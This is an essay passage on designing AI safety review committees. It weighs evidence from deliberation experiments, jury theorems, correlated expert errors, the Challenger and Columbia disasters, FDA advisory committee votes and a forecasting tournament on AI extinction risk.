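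The effect is small, about half a point on a 14-point scale. The researchers used one-sided tests and counted results as significant at the 10 per cent level, which is easier to reach than the usual standard. The combined difference would pass a stricter test, but their comparison treats people who talked in the same group as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund reach the same conclusion in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), but they drew on the same experiment, so this isn't a replication. The experiment also tested the moderator and the rules together, so it can't show which of them produced the effect.

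### Who moves, and whether they notice

In the immigration experiment, the like-minded supporters polarized because their milder members moved 0.67 points towards the stronger ones, who stayed where they were. Only supporters who had learned little during the day became more extreme, which fits Sunstein's worry that like-minded people reinforce each other without becoming better informed.

But not all polarization is of that kind. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) used the Finnish immigration experiment to challenge the assumption that polarization is suspicious and moderation is desirable. A safety committee has even more reason to resist that assumption, since a moderator would do harm by steering reviewers whose worries were justified back towards the middle.

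In a later chapter on how deliberation changes opinions, Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their minds more. On an AI committee, the less knowledgeable members might be the lawyers when the subject is a hacking test and the engineers when the subject is legal liability, so a member brought in to provide a different perspective could be the first to give it up.

Committee members may not be able to tell whether their discussion is working. *Disagreement and Deliberation* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2021) pooled the immigration and language experiments with an earlier one on nuclear power, with 542 participants in all. It measured how satisfied people were with the discussion and did not test whether groups polarized. In the language experiment, people in free talk were about as satisfied as people with rules and a moderator, even though the free-talk groups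 were the ones whose opinions became more extreme. Asking reviewers whether they had a good meeting is therefore unlikely to reveal whether their opinions have become more extreme.

Disagreement within a group didn't reduce satisfaction in discussions of immigration or the Swedish language, which should reassure managers who fear that members of a mixed committee will be unhappy. But in discussions of nuclear power, predicted satisfaction fell from about 8.7 out of 10 in the most united groups to 7.6 in the most divided. The nuclear power groups were the only ones that had to vote or write a joint statement, as a committee does. They were also larger and had a different topic, so the need to decide may not explain the drop.

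### A game with real money

Most of these participants had nothing at stake. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave 216 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, a small financial interest in the outcome. In a version of the dictator game, each person divided ten points, worth €0.50 each, between themselves and a local refugee organisation, which had no say. They chose alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous online chat, then alone again.

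Groups of selfish people became less selfish, which would not have happened if like-minded discussion always polarized. Their members kept an average of 9.04 points when alone but voted to keep 7.19 in the group round. Generous groups became slightly more selfish, going from 2.94 to 3.42, although that change could be chance. Overall, the results differed little between groups that needed unanimity and groups that took the median vote.

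This result fits the composition view poorly, but it doesn't fit the procedure view neatly either. The groups had no moderator or balanced briefing and chatted for only about five minutes, yet they became less extreme. Jachimowicz and Puppe think participants were following a norm of fairness, which was the most common theme in the chats. Strangers dividing money have an obvious option to agree on, an even split. Reviewers estimating how likely a model is to cause severe harm have no such option, so unstructured talk may be riskier for them than it was for these students.

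The moderation disappeared as soon as people chose alone again, and members of the selfish groups returned to 8.58 points. A 2026 version of the study, *Deliberation and Polarization*, calls deliberation "a temporary depolarizing mechanism", but in the risky-shift experiments the change in private opinions lasted for weeks. If safety reviewers behaved like the Karlsruhe students, a committee could publish a moderate verdict that none of its members would support the next day.

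Participants played for real money, but at most €5 each per round. The researchers also raised the cutoff between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first decisions, which makes the results for like-minded groups a little less reliable.

### What a committee could copy

The balanced brief would be the easiest rule for an AI company or standards committee to adopt, provided the right people write it. In America in One Room, experts from both parties checked the materials. The nearest equivalent in a release review would be a paper that the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent of release both accept as fair. Many reviews probably start instead from a paper by the team that built the model, which may be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true.

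Labs and standards bodies could also use trained moderators. The Finnish moderators had no interest in the outcome, so a product manager who chairs the launch meeting wouldn't qualify, however fair they try to be. According to Lindell, Strandberg and their co-authors, moderators of like-minded groups have an extra duty to make members examine their own arguments and remember that people outside the room disagree, perhaps with good reason. The Finnish rule that "no opinion is right or wrong" would have to go, because it suits a debate on language policy but not a factual question such as whether a safeguard stops dangerous requests.

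Before-and-after polling takes the least effort of the three. Each reviewer would privately write down an estimate before and after the discussion. With the five reviewers who settled on 2 per cent, executives would see that the median had fallen and that somebody had started at 8 per cent, and could ask what evidence had changed that person's mind. After twenty or thirty reviews, the company could check whether the committee usually drifts in the direction it already leans and, once it knew how the models had behaved, whether the drift had made its estimates more accurate. Polling alone wouldn't prevent drift, and on a committee of five, colleagues could probably guess who wrote what. More elaborate methods build on the same idea, including the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds.

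Random selection is much harder to copy. A random sample of the public can discuss how much risk society should accept, and some deliberative polls have asked citizens about AI, but few participants could judge whether a hacking test was well designed. Recruiting the Dallas participants also took months, longer than most companies would hold back a finished model. A committee also has to reach a decision, though its members could wait to state their preferences until they have reviewed the evidence.

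The hardest feature of the experiment to reproduce may be that participants had no stake in the outcome. The Finnish participants received a reward worth €90, such as a gift certificate, whatever they concluded, and they could change their minds without upsetting anyone they would see again. A reviewer at an AI company may own shares in it, may have spent a year on the model and will keep working with the people who want to release it. Lindell, Strandberg and their co-authors accept that real enclaves may hold firmer opinions than groups that existed for two hours. They suggest that the same rules might still work if people used them for longer, and that researchers should repeat the experiment where the discussion affects a real decision.

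## The case for small groups of experts who share an aim

Citizens in the Finnish experiments could learn what they needed to know about immigration or language policy from a short briefing, but judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes years of training. Defenders of the expertise view would therefore leave such decisions to a few specialists, and wouldn't worry much if those specialists usually agreed.

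### What a close-knit group does well

Adding members can make a committee less accurate. Suppose three reviewers answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. If two people who are right only 60 per cent of the time join them, the figure falls to 86.9 per cent. If the newcomers are right 70 per cent of the time, it rises to 90.8 per cent instead. New members can outvote individual errors, but weak ones lower the average competence, a trade-off that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a notorious issue in designing committees.

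Data from real expert panels also suggest that competence matters more than the number of experts. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared estimates that 698 experts on 40 panels made in their own fields with the true values. Averaging a panel's best guesses was barely better than picking one of its experts at random. Relying on the expert in each panel whose stated uncertainty was most accurate cut the average error from about 23,000 times the true value to 6.3 times. The size of that gap means little, because a few very large errors account for most of the first number and Cooke identified the best experts with hindsight. But experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others, so a company could look for them in advance.

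Small groups are also quicker. Five people form ten pairs who might need to settle a disagreement, while fifteen form 105. When work on the EU's AI standards fell behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC turned to a small drafting group. Members of a large body may also feel less responsible for the result and put less effort into getting it right.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to keep groups small in AI than in most fields. To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon, reviewers may have to read answers that would also help an attacker, and each extra reader could leak them. A company could give outsiders a summary instead, but they would then have to trust whoever wrote it.

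Finally, junior researchers may speak more freely among colleagues they trust. The nearest evidence comes from citizens' discussions. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, 2017) used the Finnish immigration experiment to see whether like-minded groups help people with fewer resources for taking part in politics. Those people felt that discussion was more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. But people with more resources were more active in both kinds of group, so a senior scientist may still dominate a committee whose members all agree.

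Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality*, followed a single group for longer. In 2006 they helped bring together twelve people in Silicon Valley, all from groups with little access to broadband at home, to advise on a planned public network. Over three weekends the twelve discussed a briefing paper, questioned eleven experts and wrote recommendations. They became better informed, more trusting of other people and somewhat more confident that they were qualified to take part in local politics. After the first weekend many couldn't name anything the group disagreed about. By the end all twelve could name a disagreement, yet they agreed on ten pages of recommendations.

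That is encouraging for anyone who fears that an enclave will suppress dissent, but the study had only twelve participants and a comparison group of fifteen. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups strictly at random, and the enclave had a facilitator and heard from outsiders. Karpowitz and his co-authors give enclaves qualified support ("two cheers") and recommend them as one stage of a wider discussion, with outside contact before and after. A release committee that meets in secret and reports only to its own managers would lack that contact.

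People can form an enclave by sharing an opinion, a position in relation to the issue, or an identity. Safety specialists at one company share a position and perhaps an identity, but they don't necessarily share an opinion of a particular model. This supports the case for small expert groups. However, a shared identity makes polarization more likely, as close ties do.

### When a group should become more certain

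Drift can be the correct response to evidence. Suppose five reviewers are judging whether a safeguard will withstand skilled attackers, and all start at even odds. Each runs a different test, and each result on its own would justify a 70 per cent probability that the safeguard will hold. Each result is therefore 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely if the safeguard will hold as if it won't.

The reviewers should multiply these ratios if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the safeguard will hold, one test's result doesn't help us predict another's. Five results give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6 per cent. A group that averaged its members' figures and stayed at 70 per cent would be ignoring most of its evidence. But a researcher who recorded only the reviewers' opinions would see a like-minded group move from 70 per cent to near certainty,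 and might attribute the change to social pressure.

If all five have read the same test report, their discussion adds no evidence, so they should stay at 70 per cent. Many real committees will fall between these extremes. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines such cases, where experts' opinions depend on each other because they share some of their information. In this example, two independent test results would justify 84.5 per cent, and three would justify 92.7.

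Reviewers may mistake one piece of evidence for five. They would then put the chance that the safeguard fails at 1.4 per cent when they should put it at 30 per cent. This mistake is easy to make if one reviewer cites the test report, another cites a summary of it and a third cites a colleague who read it. The calculation also assumes that people mention the tests that went badly.

### The jury theorem and its condition

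The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for trusting groups in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty. The theorem counts only groups with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time with five voters and 92.2 per cent with eleven.

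The problem is the independence condition. A secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because people may have seen the same evidence or learnt the same way of interpreting it.

Theorists have tried to preserve the independence condition by taking the shared evidence as given. Once reviewers have all read the same report, their remaining mistakes may be independent. But the theorem then requires each reviewer to be more likely right than wrong given that report, which is implausible if the report is misleading. If a flawed report leaves each reviewer with only a 30 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8 per cent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no interpretation of the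 probabilities makes both premises reasonable at once. A later version of the theorem, favoured in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for misleading evidence. In that version, larger groups still do better, but even a huge group can be only about as reliable as its shared evidence.

This is a problem for any committee, but particularly for one whose members trained together and work from the same files.

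### How much five similar experts are worth

The same point applies to numerical estimates. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely that person's estimates scatter around the truth. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of n people's estimates is then

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

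The variance of the sum of n errors has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula. As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so adding people cannot remove the shared part of the error.

The table shows how many independent people would give an average of the same accuracy.

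| Correlation between errors | Five people | Fifty people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.6, five experts provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones, and adding another forty-five provides almost no more. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low".

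A correlation of 0.6 between experts is close to what one nuclear safety panel showed, but other panels have shown less. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, checked whether experts' best guesses were too high or too low on questions with known answers. In a panel of eight from a joint European and American nuclear safety study, the average correlation between experts was about 0.55. All eight guessed too low on 8 of the 23 questions and too high on another 2. By my calculation, independent experts with the same individual tendencies would all have missed in the same direction on fewer than one question. Among five property investment managers, the correlation was 0.32, and in about half of the panels the researchers couldn't rule out independence. Cooke's later study of 40 panels used a different measure and found an average of 0.39.

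These correlations aren't exactly the r in the formula, which depends on the size of errors as well as their direction. Still, they suggest that an r of 0.6 is somewhat high but plausible for outside experts. The correlation might well be higher among reviewers at one company who have all read the same test results, though these studies didn't include such a group.

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, compared ways of combining estimates across a large database of expert panels maintained at Delft University of Technology. Where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that allowed for this produced better forecasts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* emphasises overlap in the cues that experts rely on as a cause. A committee could therefore make its members' judgements less correlated by giving them different evidence to examine,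 without replacing anyone.

According to the table, cutting the correlation between members' errors from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the error of a group of five more than adding forty-five similar colleagues does. This is the best mathematical argument for a mixed committee, but the gain disappears if the new members' errors have more than about 1.5 times the variance of the old members' errors. An outsider who reads the same papers and makes the same mistakes wouldn't lower the correlation, so organisers need to measure the effect of adding different people rather than assume it.

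### What the theorems about diversity establish

The political scientist Scott Page has popularised an equation that looks like a direct answer to the expertise view. In his diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity. If xᵢ is each person's estimate, c is the average of those estimates and t is the truth, then

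(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The five reviewers began at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 per cent, an average of 4. If the true chance of severe harm is 8 per cent, their average squared error is 20.4 and their diversity is 4.4. Subtracting the diversity gives 16, the squared error of their average, which is 4 points too low. Once they all settle on 2 per cent, their diversity is zero and the squared error rises to 36. But if the true chance is 1 per cent, settling on 2 cuts the squared error of their average from 9 to 1, even though they lose just as much diversity.

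The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't show whether a more diverse committee would be more accurate. Changing a group's diversity usually changes its members' average error too. Suppose the true chance is 4 per cent, which is exactly the five reviewers' average, and a sixth person joins who says 40. Diversity rises from 4.4 to about 184, and the average is now 6 points too high. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this objection to a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against simply choosing the most diverse group.

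In a 2004 paper, Page and the economist Lu Hong reported a bolder result, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver was a short computer procedure with three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 4, 12 and 13. It checked the value each step ahead in turn, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. Ten procedures chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better together than the ten that scored best alone. Hong and Page attributed this to the best procedures being too similar, so that they tended to get stuck in the same places.

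They also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that each sometimes fails to find the best one, and that whenever one is stuck another can improve on its answer. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that these assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. She imagines six solvers, each available in unlimited copies. If we draw fifty at random, we will almost certainly have at least one of each, and together they will always find the best answer. If we draw 10,000 and keep the best fifty, we will almost certainly have fifty copies of the single best solver, which do no better than one copy. The random group wins, but real groups of experts are not made up of identical members. Thompson also found an error in the published theorem, which needs an extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

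She objects that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness. When she reproduced it and chose groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group. Several authors have replied to her, mostly about the simulation. Romaniega sides with her and proves a rival theorem in which the group chosen for ability does better than the diverse group, by letting one member of the diverse group make one mistake that leads to a disagreement. I think this exchange mainly shows how much the results depend on the assumptions, and neither theorem can settle who should sit on a safety committee.

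The simulation may still describe some safety work fairly well. When testers try to break a safeguard, one can carry on where another got stuck, and everyone can see when an attack has worked. Different ways of searching should help there, but they should help less in estimating the chance of severe harm, because nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

### How to check an expert group

A company that relies on a close-knit group of experts needs to know how accurate they are and how far their mistakes overlap. It could assess both by adapting a method from Cooke's panels, whose members typically answered about fourteen test questions with known answers. For example, before an outside test of a filter, each reviewer could privately estimate the share of dangerous requests it will stop and give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. After twenty such questions, if a reviewer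 judges their own uncertainty well, about eighteen of their ranges should contain the right answer.

The same questions would reveal correlated errors. Five independent reviewers who are equally likely to guess too high or too low should all miss in the same direction on about one question in sixteen. If they do so on half the questions, the company should treat their agreement as little more than one person's opinion. Without such a record, agreement is hard to interpret. In Cooke's data, agreement within a panel didn't predict how well the panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the accurate ones on panels that were accurate overall and the inaccurate ones on panels that weren't.

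Before a meeting, each reviewer could also list the evidence behind their estimate. If five reviewers all relied on the same test, discussion shouldn't make the group much more confident, whereas five sound tests of different kinds might justify a large shift. To check whether members spoke freely, someone could ask each of them afterwards what the group disagreed about most, as Karpowitz and colleagues did. If private estimates ranged from 2 to 8 per cent but members can't name a disagreement, the committee probably hasn't had the discussion it needed. Where details are too dangerous to circulate, the company could clear one or two outsiders to see the evidence and the original estimates.

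None of these checks directly tests how well the group judges severe harm, which matters most. Filters produce results every week, but severe harm should be rare, and reviewers who predict filter results well may still misjudge severe harm.

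## The case that appointment and authority matter more than the mix

A company could run all of these checks, learn that its reviewers are accurate, and still ignore them. Suppose the five reviewers had settled on 12 per cent, above the company's limit of 10. On the authority view, what happens next depends less on the reviewers' mix of opinions than on their power over the person they are checking, such as the executive in charge of the launch.

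Reviewers' power depends on who appoints and removes them, who sees the evidence, who can block a release, and who must hear about disagreement. An executive who picks the reviewers can leave the most worried one off the next panel without having to win an argument. An executive who controls the evidence can show them only the tests that the model's own team chose, so they may never reach 12 per cent. If the reviewers can't block a release, it can go ahead whatever they conclude. And if the board hears only that a review took place, the executive can overrule the reviewers without facing any consequences.

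Veto power, access to information and control over appointments depend on each other. A veto is of little use to people who see only favourable results, or whom the executive can replace at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange these powers differently, but they have only a few years of decisions to compare. NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have much longer records.

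### Two readings of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather endangered the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings.

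Social scientists first explained the decision to launch Challenger as groupthink, because they found that it matched Janis's list of eight symptoms well. For example, according to Astronomy magazine, the engineers who objected were easy to stereotype because they worked for an outside firm, and NASA's staff were overconfident because they had never had a death in flight.

That reading dominated until 1996, when the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She traced the O-ring problem back through years of earlier flights. Engineers had tried to solve it with a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal. So the night before the launch,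 the Thiokol engineers were arguing against a long run of successes, and Hond reports that they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Vaughan rejects the earlier story that managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to a schedule, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book.

She also described "structural secrecy", a lack of communication between the layers of an organisation. It can happen without anyone hiding anything. Knowledge stays with the specialists who produced it, and managers further up receive a shorter and more confident version.

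The two readings suggest different remedies. If groupthink caused the launch, an outspoken outsider might have prevented it, though the Thiokol engineers were outspoken outsiders and were overruled. On Vaughan's account, a more varied group of managers would have inherited the same files, in which O-ring damage already counted as acceptable. That supports the authority view's emphasis on who sees the evidence. But it doesn't rule out the composition view, because people who had worked together for years came to share a belief that the risk was tolerable, which looks like gradual complacent drift.

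### Columbia and independent technical authority

In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes failures involving all four levers.

Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that might have shown it. Their analysis took 40 minutes to present at one meeting but was given three minutes at the meeting of the team in charge of the mission. E-mails from worried engineers at two NASA centres never reached that team. The shuttle programme also bought its safety services from the centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. In 2002, a task force had reported that NASA had no truly independent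 safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission, and had proposed giving such a body one of "three keys" needed for a launch.

NASA had received similar advice before. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created an office in 1986, but its head had no direct authority and safety staff still depended on other programmes and centres for money. Government auditors objected in 1990, but NASA left the funding as it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing that conclusion, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it isn't fully independent support for her theory.

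The board's main organisational remedy was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and be the only body able to grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it had listed as able to destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in a news report by Warwick. An equivalent rule in an AI company would prevent the team building a model from approving exceptions to its own safety limits.

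The board cited the Aerospace Corporation as evidence that independence works. This non-profit organisation checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no pressure over cost or schedule. Of those launches, 2.9 per cent failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones, though differences in rockets and budgets could account for some of the gap. The board also praised the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That programme separates technical authority from programme management, but it also trains its people intensively and makes a point of hearing minority opinions, so we can't tell from its record how much the separation of authority contributed.

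NASA did create an independent engineering capacity, and the shuttle flew again in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. The tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights to redesign it again. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely even if nothing had improved.

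### Do members with financial ties vote differently?

There have been too few shuttle disasters to analyze statistically, but the FDA's advisory committees have voted hundreds of times. The agency decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug in public. Some of those experts own shares in drug companies or consult for them. If verdicts depend mainly on who sits on the committee, removing these experts' votes should change many verdicts.

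*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie at 73 per cent of them. The paper also analysed votes at the 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no question about a particular product, and found that removing everyone with a tie wouldn't have reversed any of the results.

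Ties were still weakly associated with individual votes. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10 per cent more likely than their colleagues to support the drug. The association came from members with ties to a competitor, even though they had a financial reason to oppose the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, the members' outlook mattered more than their money, which is closer to the composition view than to bribery. The study had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the drug's own maker, too few to say much about their effect.

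*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a larger study commissioned by the FDA, extended the data to 172 meetings. Removing members with financial ties would have changed the result at 7 of the 139 meetings where anyone had disclosed one. Six of those results would have changed to or from a draw. The seventh would have reversed a 9–6 majority in favour of giving FluMist, a flu vaccine, to children aged one to four.

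Averages can hide important cases. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, 93 per cent of the votes from members who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the votes from members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie's study covered, and the FDA had classed it as a general meeting in any case.

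The type of tie also matters. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 49 per cent higher odds of voting in its favour, which would raise a 60 per cent chance of a favourable vote to 69 per cent. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the same 60 per cent chance would rise to 88 per cent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

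Excluding people with conflicts of interest has side effects too. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that after Congress effectively barred such members, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. The rules also missed some ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and often nobody disclosed this at the meeting. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes.

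A defender of the authority view can fairly say that changing the membership in this way would rarely have changed the advice. But these studies measured financial conflicts, and the composition view is about opinions. Removing a member's vote from the count also doesn't remove any influence that member's comments had on the other votes. Lurie and his co-authors partly addressed this by checking whether committees with a higher share of conflicted members were more favourable to drugs, and found no relationship.

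### How often the FDA departs from the advice

The committees can't block anything, but the FDA usually follows their recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency followed 262 of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021, or 88 per cent. The table covers votes on new drugs, and its last column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced.

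| Committee's vote | FDA's position matched after one year | FDA's position matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85 per cent) | 142 of 147 (97 per cent) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88 per cent) | 40 of 60 (67 per cent) |

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), seems to contradict this pattern, but it followed each decision for only a year. It found that the FDA departed from 22 per cent of votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. After one year, 22 of the 30 mismatches in the table were also drugs that the committee had supported and the FDA hadn't approved. The agency later approved most of those and a third of the drugs that committees had opposed, usually without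 asking the committee again, so a committee's "no" was weaker than the one-year results suggest.

An agreement rate of 88 per cent doesn't show that the committees influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advice may persuade the agency, but that members may also simply predict what it was going to do, or the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA had the opportunity to pick agreeable voters. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 658 of the 1,315 voters at 88 meetings were temporary members taking part in a specific meeting. But there's little sign in the paper's figures that the agency did this. The majority among temporary members matched the FDA's later action 87.5 per cent of the time, and the majority among permanent members 80.7 per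 cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee at all. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) describes a newer practice of convening ad hoc panels with apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on topics the administration favors. Similarly, an AI company could report a high rate of following its safety committee's advice if it consulted the committee only about models it wasn't worried about.

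### Advice without a veto, and power without a mix

The usual reply to the authority view is that public advice can matter even without a veto. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although 10 of the 11 committee members had voted against it, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Three members resigned, and the resulting row was possible only because the vote was public. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the agency followed every committee recommendation in 2022. The agency may have become more careful about overruling committees, or about which questions it put to them.

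Committees may also delay decisions they can't stop. Among the new drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Weak evidence would make both the committee and the agency hesitate, so the vote can't explain the whole difference. But in six cases a committee voted against a drug, then voted for it at a second meeting, and only then did the FDA approve it.

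The mix of opinions affects how much weight advice carries. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA departed from the advice more often when the committee was less united. A mixed AI committee that splits 3–2 against a release may therefore be easier to overrule than a like-minded one that drifts into a 5–0 vote against it, even if the split committee did the better work. A written record of the minority's reasons could reduce that disadvantage. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the FDA must publish its scientific reviews 30 days after approving a new drug, so outsiders can read what its own reviewers thought. If AI labs had to do the same, executives might be less willing to release a model despite their reviewers' concerns.

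The strongest evidence against the authority view comes from the appeals courts. Federal judges have almost every institutional advantage. They are hard to remove, they hear evidence from both sides, their rulings are binding, and they can publish dissents. Their decisions still vary with the colleagues who sit beside them. An independent safety authority at NASA would have had the power to stop flights over foam strikes, but if all its engineers had come from the programme that regarded foam as a maintenance problem, they might have signed the waiver themselves. Authority also makes it more harmful for a group to drift into needless alarm. An advisory panel that does so produces a memo, whereas one with a veto can hold back a safe model, and the more independent it is, the fewer people can correct it.

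## Do views on AI risk move when people deliberate?

None of the judges, jurors, engineers or students in the studies so far was estimating the risk from AI. People who estimate that risk for a living have often thought about it for years, argued about it in public and chosen their jobs because of their views. An afternoon's discussion may therefore change their minds less than it changes the minds of citizens who have just read a briefing on language policy. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 and 2023 brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, had them debate it for weeks and recorded their estimates before and after.

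### A tournament of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions on subjects such as foreign elections. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related dangers.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could change its own one last time.

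The organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 for accuracy, so they had teammates vote on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. They also gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what the others would forecast.

At the start, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates; the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger puts little weight on this partial convergence. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and growing public attention to AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts.

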